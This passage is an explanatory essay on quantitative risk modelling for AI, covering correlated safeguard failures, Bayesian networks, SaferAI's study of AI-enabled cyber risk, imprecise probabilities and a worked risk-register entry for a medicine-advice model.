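Multiplying the three means gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%, about a third of the correct figure. This wrongly treats the second and third filters as independent chances to catch the answer. If the first filter misses it, the filters probably don't work on slang, so the others will probably miss it too.

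The gap between the product of the means and the true mean grows with the number of steps. For ten such filters, the product is 0.1% and the true mean is 17%. The gap also grows with the team's uncertainty about the shared rate. If two filters share a miss rate with a mean of 10%, multiplying the means gives a 1% chance that both fail. The true mean chance is 1.4% if the miss rate has a Beta(2, 18) distribution. But an engineer with a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, who expects a filter to be either nearly perfect or broken, should put the chance at 5.5%.

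When any one of several routes is enough to cause harm, ignoring the shared unknown makes the risk look too high. Suppose a dangerous answer could reach users by three routes, each open with a probability of 10% or 90% as before. Multiplying the mean probabilities that each route is closed, then subtracting the result from one, gives an 87.5% chance that at least one is open. The true mean is 63.5%. Murray and colleagues treat cases where someone can try only one route separately. The team should then average the routes' probabilities, weighted by how likely each is to be chosen.

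Monte Carlo sampling accounts for a shared unknown only if the program draws the shared rate once per round and uses it for every step that depends on it. If the program draws a new rate for each filter, the estimate will converge on 12.5% over thousands of rounds.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Each node stands for one quantity, and each arrow runs from a quantity to one that it directly influences. The arrows never form a loop. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of states of its parents, the nodes that point to it.

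Suppose 10% of users who ask about the drug combination use slang names. These names make both the medicine model and its filter more likely to fail, so the node "slang" has arrows to "dangerous answer" and "filter misses".

| | Slang names | Standard names |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations | 10% | 90% |
| Model gives a dangerous answer | 1% | 0.1% |
| Filter misses a dangerous answer | 50% | 2% |
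| Dangerous answer gets through | 0.5% | 0.002% |

Overall, a dangerous answer gets through in 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.002% = 0.052% of conversations. An analyst who left out the slang node would multiply the average error rate (0.19%) by the average miss rate (6.8%) and get 0.013%, a quarter of the correct rate.

The team can also use the network to reason from effects to causes. If a dangerous answer has got through, the probability that the user wrote in slang is 0.05% ÷ 0.052%, or about 97%. Teaching the filter to handle slang as well as it handles standard names would therefore cut the risk by a factor of about 14, while halving the model's error rate would only halve the risk.

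Older techniques can represent part of this. An event tree follows the possible consequences of one initial event, and a fault tree works back from a failure to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Touzet and colleagues review both for use with AI. Murray and colleagues place small trees inside a Bayesian network, because trees alone handle shared causes and new evidence poorly.

### SaferAI's study of cyber risk

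In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published one of the first attempts to apply these methods to AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much AI adds to the yearly economic damage from nine kinds of cyberattack, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The researchers chose the nine from hundreds of combinations of attacker, target and method, favouring attacks that are already common and that AI would noticeably help.

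Each scenario has four factors:

expected damage per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack.

The researchers divided an attack into broad stages, such as getting into a network and moving around inside it, and assumed that the attack succeeds only if every stage does. Experts estimated the probability that each stage would succeed, given that the previous one had.

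They first used past incidents and published statistics to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers make little or no use of AI, and had a specialist review each scenario. To estimate the effect of AI, they relied on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Cybench consists of 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. Experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had full access to an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.

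This is a lot of work for the experts. One scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each person had to provide 50 best guesses, each with a range, a confidence level and reasons. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted assessed a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different professional backgrounds, and a human specialist checked the answers for implausible values.

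The researchers fitted beta and PERT distributions to the answers and combined them by Monte Carlo sampling. In each round, the program picked one expert at random and drew every factor from that expert's distributions. Suppose one expert gives each of three stages a 10% chance of success and another gives each a 90% chance. Picking one expert for the whole attack gives a mean chance of success of 36.5%, whereas picking an expert separately for each stage would give 12.5%, because it would mix one person's pessimism about AI with another's optimism.

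This preserves the disagreement between experts, but not the links between one expert's uncertainties about different stages. If AI turns out to be better at one stage than she expected, it will probably be better at the next stage too, and independent draws from her distributions miss this. Specifying in each question what the AI can do removes some of the shared uncertainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they don't model how a higher chance of success might attract more attackers. More attackers would raise expected damage above the study's figures.

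### What the nine scenarios showed

In seven of the nine scenarios, expected damage was higher with the best AI of late 2025 than with no AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

To see which factors drove the change, the researchers compared the logarithms of the factors' increases. Because the factors are multiplied together, these logarithms add up to the logarithm of the total increase. For example, if the number of attackers doubles, the probability of success quadruples, damage per attack doubles and the number of attempts stays the same, total damage rises 16-fold. On this scale, half of the increase is due to the probability of success and a quarter each to the number of attackers and the damage per attack. No factor dominated across the scenarios, and the number of attempts was never the main driver.

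In the two remaining scenarios, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. The simulated experts argued that current AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges than their starting no-AI estimates, which lowers the mean. Suppose the no-AI estimate of damage is a PERT distribution with a most probable value of $10,000 and limits of $0 and $100,000. Its mean is about $23,000. If a simulated expert raises the most probable value to $12,000 but sets the limits at $5,000 and $25,000, the mean falls by 44% to $13,000. The lower upper limit reduces the mean even though the expert predicted more damage in a typical attack.

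### Human and simulated experts

Both groups assessed the scenario about small companies, so the researchers could compare them.

| | Nine human experts | Five simulated experts |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Basis for comparison | Within 6% on average, never more than 15% away |
| Quantities, such as number of attackers | Basis for comparison | Up to 70% lower |
| Disagreement within the group | Larger | Smaller |
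| Effect of a more capable AI on total risk | Always an increase | Sometimes a decrease |
| Upper tail as AI capability rises | Becomes heavier | No clear pattern |

The agreement on probabilities offers limited reassurance because three of the four factors are quantities, and errors in them multiply. If the simulated experts put each quantity at half the human figure, their total would be an eighth of the human total, and if they put each 70% lower, it would be about a thirty-seventh. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones, so the researchers warn that the totals for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

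The difference in the tails matters even more for a method meant to show uncertainty. The human experts became less sure as the questions moved from existing AI to systems nobody had seen, as one would expect. Their distributions were so lopsided that a minority of extreme rounds largely determined the mean, which was higher than three-quarters of the results. The simulated experts were most certain about the AI of late 2025, but their uncertainty did not rise steadily for later systems. A register filled in by simulated experts could therefore understate both the risk from future systems and the uncertainty about it.

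Some simulated answers were also inconsistent. The simulated experts were told that an AI able to solve a hard task could solve all the easier ones, so their estimates of its help to attackers should never have fallen as the tasks got harder, but sometimes they did. The researchers suggest that their difficulty ranking might be wrong, or that the simulated experts reacted to how relevant a particular task seemed. Human experts saw all the tasks together, which may have prompted them to give steadily rising answers. They also made mistakes. One gave a figure three times lower than the no-AI value, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

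Murray and colleagues also checked whether the human experts' stated uncertainty was reasonable. An expert who disagrees with equally well-informed colleagues has some reason to doubt her own answer, so her ranges should be wider where her best guess is further from the group's average. For each expert, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between the width of the range and the distance from the average, where 1 means that they always rise together and 0 that they are unrelated. The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts clearly widened their ranges when they were outliers, but at least one hardly did.

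This tests consistency rather than accuracy, since the whole group could be wrong, and a lone expert who is rightly confident because of better information would score badly. The units may also inflate the correlation, because estimates of damage in dollars produce large ranges and large disagreements regardless of who answers, while estimates of probabilities produce small ones.

The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. They consider the estimates more useful for comparisons, such as which attacks or stages deserve attention first. Even comparisons need care, because the apparent fall in risk in two scenarios came partly from the shape of the simulated experts' ranges. The models also leave out improvements in defence and the safeguards that might keep attackers from using an AI system. Because the experts described uncertainty about average damage, the results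 probably understate rare, extreme losses.

### The Berkeley proposal for risk thresholds

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed using Bayesian networks to decide when an AI system's cyber risk becomes intolerable. Many AI companies have published thresholds at which they would add safeguards, but these often depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" or "significant", and a system can only be above or below them. The Berkeley researchers would break each threshold into measurable variables connected in a network. The final node would give probabilities for risk levels such as "low", "medium", "high" and "intolerable", and test results, incident reports and expert judgements would update these probabilities.

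They sketch a network for phishing, in which variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters affect whether an employee opens a malicious message. The sketch shows how the parts would fit together but doesn't estimate the actual risk. The researchers admit that there is no standard method for turning the results of AI evaluations into probabilities. SaferAI dealt with the same problem by asking experts what a benchmark result would mean in practice. Their answers about quantities varied widely, which shows how hard that is.

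A Bayesian network specifies how quantities depend on one another, while Monte Carlo sampling is a way to calculate the result. SaferAI used both, with distributions that came largely from expert judgement. Jackson and colleagues prefer Bayesian networks to Monte Carlo simulation, which they say typically needs historical data to define its distributions, but this overstates the contrast. Networks also need numerical inputs, and the number required grows quickly. A node with three parents, each with four possible states, needs a separate distribution for each of the 64 combinations of parent states. If the node itself has four states, that makes 192 probabilities to estimate, since the fourth in each distribution follows from the other three.

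The Berkeley researchers stress that someone must regularly review a network's structure as well as its numbers. For example, if users of the medicine service began to send photographs of their pill boxes, revising the slang probabilities would not capture this new route to a wrong dose.

### Bands in Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth. They say they prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. In their framework, Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI, assessors examine an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the outside world and the areas of life it could affect, to find risks that a detailed study of a few familiar ones would miss.

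Assessors trace each pathway in both directions. Working forwards from the medicine model's errors, they would find the chain already described. Working backwards from a poisoned user, they might discover another way the advice could have got through, which is that the pharmacist approves questions in bulk on busy days. Assessors then put the likelihood and severity of each scenario into broad bands instead of fitting distributions. In this framework, Bayesian networks are an optional addition for groups of pathways that depend on one another.

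According to Murray and colleagues, the framework's suggested formula for likelihood has just three parts:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse).

Multiplying probabilities given as bands produces a wider band. If each of the three probabilities lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand. It reaches those extremes only if all three probabilities are at the same end of their bands. If the values are independent and spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, the middle 90% of the products still spans a factor of about 46. An assessor who reports a single tenfold band for the product is therefore either using further information or claiming more precision than her inputs support.

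The project's web page *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* lists other weaknesses. Different assessors may give inconsistent probabilities for unprecedented scenarios, and a thorough assessment takes time and expertise that small organisations may lack.

### How much detail is worth having

Both SaferAI and the Berkeley researchers value detail because it makes assumptions visible. Two people who disagree about a total of 9% can argue indefinitely without finding out why they disagree. If they break the estimate into a chain of steps, they may find that they disagree only about how often the filter misses slang, which a day of testing could settle. Narrow questions are also easier to answer, and answering them shows which step limits the risk.

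Murray and colleagues acknowledge drawbacks to splitting a stage into steps. An expert who judges a whole stage can draw on experience of many ways it might happen, including some she couldn't list. A team that lists specific routes will leave some out. Experts may also picture different circumstances for different steps, in which case their combined answers don't describe a coherent event. SaferAI's models make no allowance for unlisted routes. Suppose a team identifies three independent routes to an injury, each with a 2% yearly probability. Together they give 5.9%. If there is also a 5% chance of an injury by some route nobody has thought of, the total rises to 10.6%, and the increase comes from a number with no evidence behind it.

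Whether splitting a risk into more parts makes the total more accurate depends largely on whether the errors in the parts are independent. Suppose an assessor estimates ten parts and each estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, some cancel out and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.6. If they all go in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 58. A direct guess that is typically wrong by a factor of 5 is less accurate than the product with independent errors, but far more accurate than the product when the errors all go the same way. Experts who share a general optimism or pessimism about AI will be closer to the second case, and none of these methods removes that problem.

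A team can guard against this by also asking assessors to estimate the total directly, before they see the calculated one. Suppose the chain gives the medicine entry a 9% chance of an injury, but the assessors' direct estimates average 30%. The chain may lack a route to injury that the assessors had in mind, such as the pharmacist's bulk approvals, or the assessors may be reacting to a newspaper story. Either way, the team knows to investigate the difference, which it couldn't have seen with only one figure.

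The company can measure three of the four factors in the medicine chain by counting conversations, testing the model and testing the filter. For many AI risks, a team can measure almost none of the factors. AIGI recommends quantitative estimates wherever modelling is possible, but acknowledges that the error bars are too large for some risks. For those, it advises assessors to work through scenarios systematically and convey the level of risk clearly without quantitative estimates.

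## Using ranges when no single distribution can be defended

An assessor who cannot defend exact probabilities can still use numerical ranges. The example distribution for the medicine entry puts 40% on "possible" and 15% on "likely". Another distribution might put 30% on "possible" and 25% on "likely", and nothing in the test reports favours either one. Yet switching to the second would raise the probability of a score of 16 or more from 20% to 30%, and the mean yearly probability of an injury from 16.3% to 20.3%.

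Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Anyone who puts the probability that the next object is toothpaste at 18%, 54% or 91% will struggle to justify that figure. More computing power would not help, because the evidence doesn't settle the probability. The evidence about AI failures can be similarly inconclusive. Touzet and colleagues expect deep uncertainty about AI systems to last as long as developers fit them to data instead of assembling them from parts they understand.

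### Lower and upper probabilities

One remedy is to keep every distribution that the assessor considers compatible with the evidence. Philosophers call this imprecise probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one exact distribution. The lower probability of an event is the smallest that any member gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. The two are linked:

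lower probability of X = 1 − upper probability of not-X.

For the medicine entry, the assessor might defend these ranges:

| Level | Single distribution | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Unlikely | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Possible | 40% | 25% | 50% |
| Likely | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Almost certain | 5% | 2% | 10% |

The upper bounds add up to 145%, so the levels cannot all be at their upper bounds at once. To find the lowest probability of reaching the treatment threshold, the team gives "rare" and "unlikely" their upper bounds, 20% and 40%, which leaves 40% for the other levels. To find the highest, it gives them their lower bounds, 5% and 20%, which leaves 75%. The same method gives the other figures for the register:

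| Register entry | Single distribution | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a score of 12 or more | 60% | 40–75% |
| Probability of a score of 16 or more | 20% | 12–35% |
| Mean yearly probability of an injury | 16% | 10–26% |
| Mean score | 11 | 9.4–12.6 |

With a single distribution, the entry is more likely than not to reach the threshold. The ranges show that the evidence doesn't support even that conclusion, so the team also needs a rule for what to do when a range straddles the threshold.

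The bounds can be read as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the entry belongs at "possible" or above. The assessor would pay up to $40 for it and would sell it for no less than $75. Between those prices she would neither buy nor sell, whereas someone with the single distribution would buy below $60 and sell above it. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley, 2022) cites a theorem that a person's highest buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lower probabilities of some set of distributions. Coherent here means that no combination of the bets the person accepts guarantees a loss, and that the person never turns down a guaranteed gain.

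Exact estimates can also produce a range when nobody knows how two events are related. If their probabilities are *p* and *q*, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q).

Suppose the filter misses 10% of dangerous answers and a pharmacist who checks every answer would overlook 20%. Both checks then fail on between 0% and 10% of dangerous answers. If the failures were independent, the figure would be 2%, but the team would have to justify that assumption. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that might be correlated, and that most current AI risk models treat the parameters as independent. With the bounds, the team doesn't need to estimate the correlations, though the resulting range may be too wide to be useful.

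### Bounds on a whole distribution

A probability box applies the same idea to a continuous quantity. *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) defines it by two curves, which give lower and upper bounds on the probability that the quantity is at or below each value. Any distribution that stays between the curves is allowed.

Suppose the assessor will defend only three statements about the yearly probability of an injury: it is at least 0.1%, it is at most 50%, and it is as likely to be above 5% as below. Her probability box is then:

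| Value | Probability that the yearly figure is at or below it |
|---|---|
| Under 0.1% | 0% |
| From 0.1% to just under 5% | 0–50% |
| From 5% to just under 50% | 50–100% |
| 50% or more | 100% |

The mean could be as low as 2.6%, if half the belief is at 0.1% and half at 5%, or as high as 27.5%, if half is at 5% and half at 50%. A beta curve fitted to her three statements would have a single mean, but much of that precision would come from the choice of curve. Ferson and colleagues add that knowing something about the distribution's shape, such as that it has only one peak, can narrow the box considerably.

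A box can also enclose several alternative curves. The three curves fitted earlier to one assessor's answers give probabilities of 16%, 0% and 12% that the value is above 15%. A team that cannot choose between the curves can record the probability as a range of 0–16%.

### Rating the knowledge behind a number

In *Expressing and communicating uncertainty in relation to quantitative risk analysis*, Flage and Aven hold that a probability expresses the assessor's uncertainty given her background knowledge, and is not itself uncertain. They therefore keep the single number, but they also rate the assumptions in that background knowledge, because those might be wrong.

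An assumption has "significant" uncertainty if people understand the process poorly, the assumption is a strong simplification, data are missing or unreliable, or experts disagree. It has "minor" uncertainty only if the process is well understood, the assumption is very reasonable, good data are plentiful and experts broadly agree. Anything in between is "moderate". The analyst then works out how much the assumption would have to change to alter the conclusion. In Flage and Aven's example of an oil platform, two data sources imply very different numbers of gas leaks. They rate the effect of the number of leaks on the risk as significant because the calculated risk is roughly proportional to it.

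For the medicine entry, the causal chain gave a yearly chance of injury of about 9%. If only one of its four factors changed, that factor would have to fall by about 70% to bring the chance below 3%, which would move the entry to "unlikely" and change its score to 8.

| Assumption | Uncertainty | Is a 70% fall plausible? | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 relevant conversations a year | Minor: the company can count them | Hardly | Minor |
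| The model errs in 0.2% of them | Moderate: tests exist but found few failures | Yes | Moderate |
| The filter misses 10% of errors | Significant: engineers invented the test answers | Yes | Significant |
| 20% of the users who receive a dangerous answer come to harm | Significant: there are no data | Yes | Significant |

The chain also gave a 63% chance that the entry reaches the treatment threshold, slightly more than the 60% from the assessor's distribution over the levels. The register might read: "63% probability of reaching the threshold, from the causal chain. Knowledge weak: filter untested on real questions, no data on how users respond." This entry identifies what to investigate, which the range of 40–75% does not, but it doesn't show how far off the 63% might be.

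Flage and Aven give no formula for combining the ratings with the probability, and leave managers to make an overall judgement. Later work reversed the scale, so that significant uncertainty became weak "strength of knowledge". Aven (2017) applied the approach to risk matrices in *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects*. In *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, Taarup (2025) calls for more debate about how well such ratings work in national reports that combine many risks.

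### Confidence terms

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, also rates probability separately from the knowledge behind it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out two scales. Confidence in a finding runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how far the evidence and experts agree. Likelihood runs from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain".

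The confidence and likelihood scales are easy to mix up. If an assessor writes "likely, low confidence", a reader may wonder whether the assessor has already lowered the likelihood to reflect the low confidence. In the IPCC's fifth assessment, author teams handled the relationship differently and often did not explain how. The same likelihood word can also have a different meaning in a register. Canada in Changing Climate's *Confidence levels and likelihood statements used in this report* explains that "likely" on the IPCC scale means a probability above 66%. In the medicine register it means 30% to 70%, so a team that borrows the confidence scale should keep its own likelihood levels.

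### Several models side by side

A team can also estimate the same risk in several ways and record every result. Earlier calculations for the medicine service gave four figures for the yearly probability of an injury:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly probability |
|---|---|
| Comparable services | 3.3% |
| Causal chain | 9% |
| Assessor's distribution over the levels | 16% |
| The company's earlier versions | 25% |

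The highest of the four estimates is nearly eight times the lowest, but all four fall within "possible", so the choice of model doesn't change the level. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. The agreement here is weaker evidence than it looks, because the assessor had read the same test reports that supplied figures for the chain.

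Models can give different estimates of a risk and still rank the safeguards in the same order. The shared ranking is enough for choosing between safeguards, but a team checking whether a risk exceeds a limit may need the highest credible estimate.

Bayesian model averaging combines models by weighting each according to how well it has predicted events. Weather forecasters can score their models every day, but the medicine company would learn slowly. The model based on comparable services gave a 93% chance of two years without an injury, and the one based on earlier versions gave 56%. If the two models started with equal weights, the weights would now be 62% and 38%.

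### The Bayesian reply

Defenders of exact probabilities reply that a wide distribution already expresses ignorance. An assessor can record how far new evidence should move her estimate by giving her distribution a weight, as the two engineers did for the filter, without using a range.

Critics also object that ranges can leave a choice undetermined. Elga shows this with two bets, and the same example works with safeguards. Suppose the company is certain that either the model or the filter caused the medicine failure, and its probability that the model did ranges from 10% to 80%. Repairing either part costs $10,000 and prevents $25,000 of harm if that part caused the failure.

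| | If the model is to blame | If the filter is to blame | Range of expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the model | +$15,000 | −$10,000 | −$7,500 to +$10,000 |
| Repair the filter | −$10,000 | +$15,000 | −$5,000 to +$12,500 |
| Repair both | +$5,000 | +$5,000 | +$5,000 |

Many decision rules for ranges let the company decline either repair, because some distribution in its set makes that repair a loss. If it considers the repairs one after the other, it may decline both and miss a guaranteed gain of $5,000. Elga concludes that perfectly rational people always have exact probabilities. The company could avoid the mistake by always using the midpoint of the range, 45%, but Elga objects that it would then be acting on an exact probability, which the range was meant to avoid.

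Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, answers that at least one rule for ranges forbids declining both, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Elga has acknowledged this. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reject Elga's assumptions about rational choice as too strong and hold that a reasonable rule may permit declining both. A risk team can avoid the loss in this example without settling the dispute, by comparing combinations of safeguards instead of approving them one at a time.

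### Why an even spread is not neutral

Using a wide distribution to express ignorance has a more serious problem. An assessor who knows nothing about a failure might put 20% on each of the five levels. This implies a 40% chance that the failure is "likely" or worse, which is a strong claim for someone who knows nothing. The 40% also depends on how the scale is divided into levels. The table shows the result of spreading belief evenly over different descriptions of the same risk, with "likely" starting at a yearly probability of 30%.

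| What the assessor spreads her belief over evenly | Probability of "likely" or worse |
|---|---|
| Five levels | 40% |
| Four levels, with the top two merged | 25% |
| Yearly probability, from 0.1% to 100% | 70% |
| Logarithm of the yearly probability, same limits | 17% |
| Average number of years between injuries, from 1 to 1,000 | 0.2% |

Bradley discusses a well-known version of this puzzle, in which a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two metres. Spreading probability evenly over side length gives a 50% chance that the next cube's side is at most one metre. Spreading it evenly over face area, which can be up to four square metres, gives the same event a 25% chance, because a cube with a side of at most one metre has a face area of at most one square metre.

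Some Bayesians answer that the assessor should spread her belief over whichever quantity is basic according to her evidence. This might work for a factory that specifies side lengths, but a register's five levels usually come from a template written by someone who knew nothing about this failure. Other Bayesians say that any coherent distribution is permissible. In that case, the 40% describes the assessor's belief, and the register should not present it as a neutral starting point.

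Allowing every possible distribution avoids the problem, because the probability of "likely" or worse is then 0–100% however the scale is divided, but it also leaves the assessor unable to learn from new evidence.

### Learning from evidence with ranges

To update a set of distributions, the team applies Bayes' rule to each one. The test described earlier exposes a remaining flaw four times out of five and never raises a false alarm, so a clean result divides the odds of a flaw by five. If the prior range is 10–90%, the posterior range is about 2–64%. If the prior range is 0–100%, it stays at 0–100% after any number of clean tests, because the set always includes distributions that put the probability of a flaw at 100% or arbitrarily close to it. Philosophers call this belief inertia, and Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* argues that the problem is widespread.

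Bradley argues that a large class of imprecise beliefs avoids this problem. One way is to leave the prior mean open but fix the prior's weight. Suppose the prior counts as two earlier tests of the filter, with anywhere from zero to two misses. The estimated miss rate is then 0–100% before testing, 0–3.8% after 50 tests without a miss, and 1.9–5.8% after 50 tests with one miss. The assessor has to defend the weight but not a starting estimate. With a weight of ten tests, the upper bound after 50 clean tests would be 16.7%. If she left the weight open as well, the range would be stuck again, because a heavy enough prior can outweigh any number of tests.

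Evidence does not always narrow a range. After two years without an injury, the earlier ranges for the medicine entry give a mean yearly probability of 5–11%, down from 10–26%. The probability of reaching the threshold falls from 40–75% to 28–65%, a slightly wider range.

In extreme cases, new evidence can widen an exact probability to the full range of 0–100%. Suppose you know nothing about a claim, but someone else knows whether it is true. She writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with the true statement on heads, and hides which side is heads. Before the toss, the probability of heads is 50%. If the claim lands face up, the coin shows heads only if the claim is true, so the probability of heads is now 0–100%. The same happens if the denial lands face up. A wider range after a test therefore doesn't prove that a team made a mistake.

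### Failures nobody has listed

All of these methods describe uncertainty only about failures that someone has thought of. Jackson and colleagues warn that models built from a selection of scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk, and that no objective test can show when the list of scenarios is long enough. In *Risk Tiers*, a memo published by AIGI, Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025) expect rapidly improving AI to bring risks that nobody currently anticipates.

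A register can include an entry for "other" failures, so that readers do not mistake the listed risks for the total. The company may be able to estimate how many incidents this entry should cover from its past incidents. Suppose its earlier products had 12 incidents, and three matched no entry in the register at the time. With a prior that again counts as two observations, between 3/14 and 5/14 of future incidents (about 21–36%) will be unlisted. If the listed failures together are expected to cause 0.3 incidents a year, the "other" entry should add roughly 0.08 to 0.17.

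This estimate assumes that the company can foresee failures in the new product as well as it did in the old ones. A model that can place orders or edit medical records could fail in ways that a model that only answers questions could not, so the old record would be a poor guide to its failures. Past incidents are also weak evidence of how bad an unlisted failure could be, so an impact level for "other" would be close to a guess.

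The team also can't update the "other" entry in the usual way. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something we haven't thought of" doesn't imply a probability for any particular test result. The team can list a newly discovered failure separately, but no rule determines how much probability should stay under "other". The discovery might mean that one fewer unknown failure remains, or that the original search was poor and many more remain.

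The entry can still have an owner and a planned response. No filter can target an unknown failure, but the company can log incidents that match no existing entry, release the model to a few users first, and keep a way to withdraw it quickly.

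## Recording the result and deciding with it

The medicine entry began with one likelihood level, one impact level and a score of 12. Suppose that three assessors have now spread their probability over the levels, just before version 2.1 of the model goes into service. The event they scored assumes that the pharmacist filter is running, so the planned response is now a stronger one, which is to switch off all advice on doses. A complete entry might look like this:

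| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | The model's advice on dose for this drug combination injures at least one user |
| Period and exposure | 1 January to 31 December 2027, about 2,000 conversations |
| Conditions | Version 2.1, with the pharmacist filter running |
| Impact and owner | 4 (health); product manager |
| Distribution | Rare 10%, unlikely 30%, possible 40%, likely 15%, almost certain 5% |
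| Yearly probability at each level | 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50%, 90% |
| Summary | Mean yearly probability 16%; 60% chance of a score of 12 or more |
| Credible interval | "Rare" to "likely" (0.1% to 50% a year), which holds 95% |
| Disagreement | Engineer 20/45/30/4/1, mean 6%; safety analyst 8/30/45/13/4, mean 15%; pharmacist 2/15/45/28/10, mean 28%. Equal weights. The pharmacist expects slang names to get past the filter |
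| Evidence | The filter blocked 50 of 50 dangerous answers, all invented by engineers. No record of real use. Other estimates: 3% (comparable services), 9% (causal chain), 25% (earlier versions) |
| What would change it | An injury would raise the mean to about 50%. Without one, it would fall to 14% after three months and 10% after a year. A new model version reopens the entry |
| Planned response | Switch off advice on doses if the decision rule requires it |
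| Next review | 1 April 2027 |

The interval leaves out no more than 5% of the probability at either end. This excludes "almost certain", which contributes more than a quarter of the mean, so the interval cannot replace the full distribution. The figures for what would change the entry come from Bayes' rule and assume that the company hears about every injury.

Few registers have a field for what would change the score, but *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, offers a model for one. It gives companies with the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their duties under the AI Act. Companies that sign it must report the foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for accepting a risk would no longer hold. They must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model or its use changes materially,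 or after a serious incident. For their most capable models, they must also update it at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model that has not changed. The Code lists events that trigger an update but not how far each would move the risk estimate, which the medicine company can add if it uses a distributional score.

### Shorter entries for minor risks

The entry for a minor risk needs only the event, the period, the owner, one level with a reason, the trigger for reopening the entry and a review date. The team can leave out the distributions, the interval, the disagreement and the alternative estimates if the score would stay below the treatment threshold even at the highest likelihood level that any assessor considers plausible. A catastrophe that seems "unlikely" scores 10, but a short entry would omit a 10% chance that it belongs at "likely", where it would score 20.

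Most of the expense of a full entry is people's time. Jackson and colleagues say that expert judgement is time- and resource-intensive and typically needs a structured setting and an experienced facilitator. If three assessors each spend two hours on an entry, the facilitator spends four and an analyst spends two, the entry takes 12 hours, while an ordinary score might take half an hour. For ten risks, the difference is 115 hours. At $100 an hour, one full entry costs $1,200, which is a small sum if the entry changes an expensive decision but is not worth spending if the decision would be the same at every level.

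### Four rules and one entry

To decide, the company has to compare the risk with the cost of removing it. Suppose it counts both in units of $10,000. It values an injury at 100, including the harm to the user, and switching off advice on doses for a year would cost 10 and remove the risk entirely. Reasonable-looking rules then disagree about the same entry:

| Rule | Calculation | Switch off? |
|---|---|---|
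| Score threshold, using the mean level | 2.75 × 4 = 11, below 12 | No |
| Expected loss | 16.3% × 100 = 16.3, above the cost of 10 | Yes |
| Exceedance probability, with a tolerance of 25% | 20% chance that the level is "likely" or above | No |
| Safety margin, using the top of the credible interval | 4 × 4 = 16, above 12 | Yes |

The expected-loss rule assumes that the company can measure injuries and lost service in the same units and cares only about the average result. It favours switching off whenever the mean probability is above 10 ÷ 100, or 10%. With a mean of 16.3%, any injury value above about 61 leads to the same decision, so the company doesn't need an exact one. The decision would also stay the same if the 5% on "almost certain" moved down to "possible", because the expected loss would be 12.3, still above the threshold of 10.

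To use an exceedance rule, somebody must first decide which outcome is intolerable and how large a chance of it to accept. Here, a limit of 10% instead of 25% would require the company to switch off. The result also doesn't depend on how far beyond the threshold the risk might be. If the 15% on "likely" moved to "almost certain", the exceedance probability would stay at 20% while the expected loss rose to 22.3. The rule also leaves out the cost of removing the risk, so the company could keep the risk under the rule even if removing it were free.

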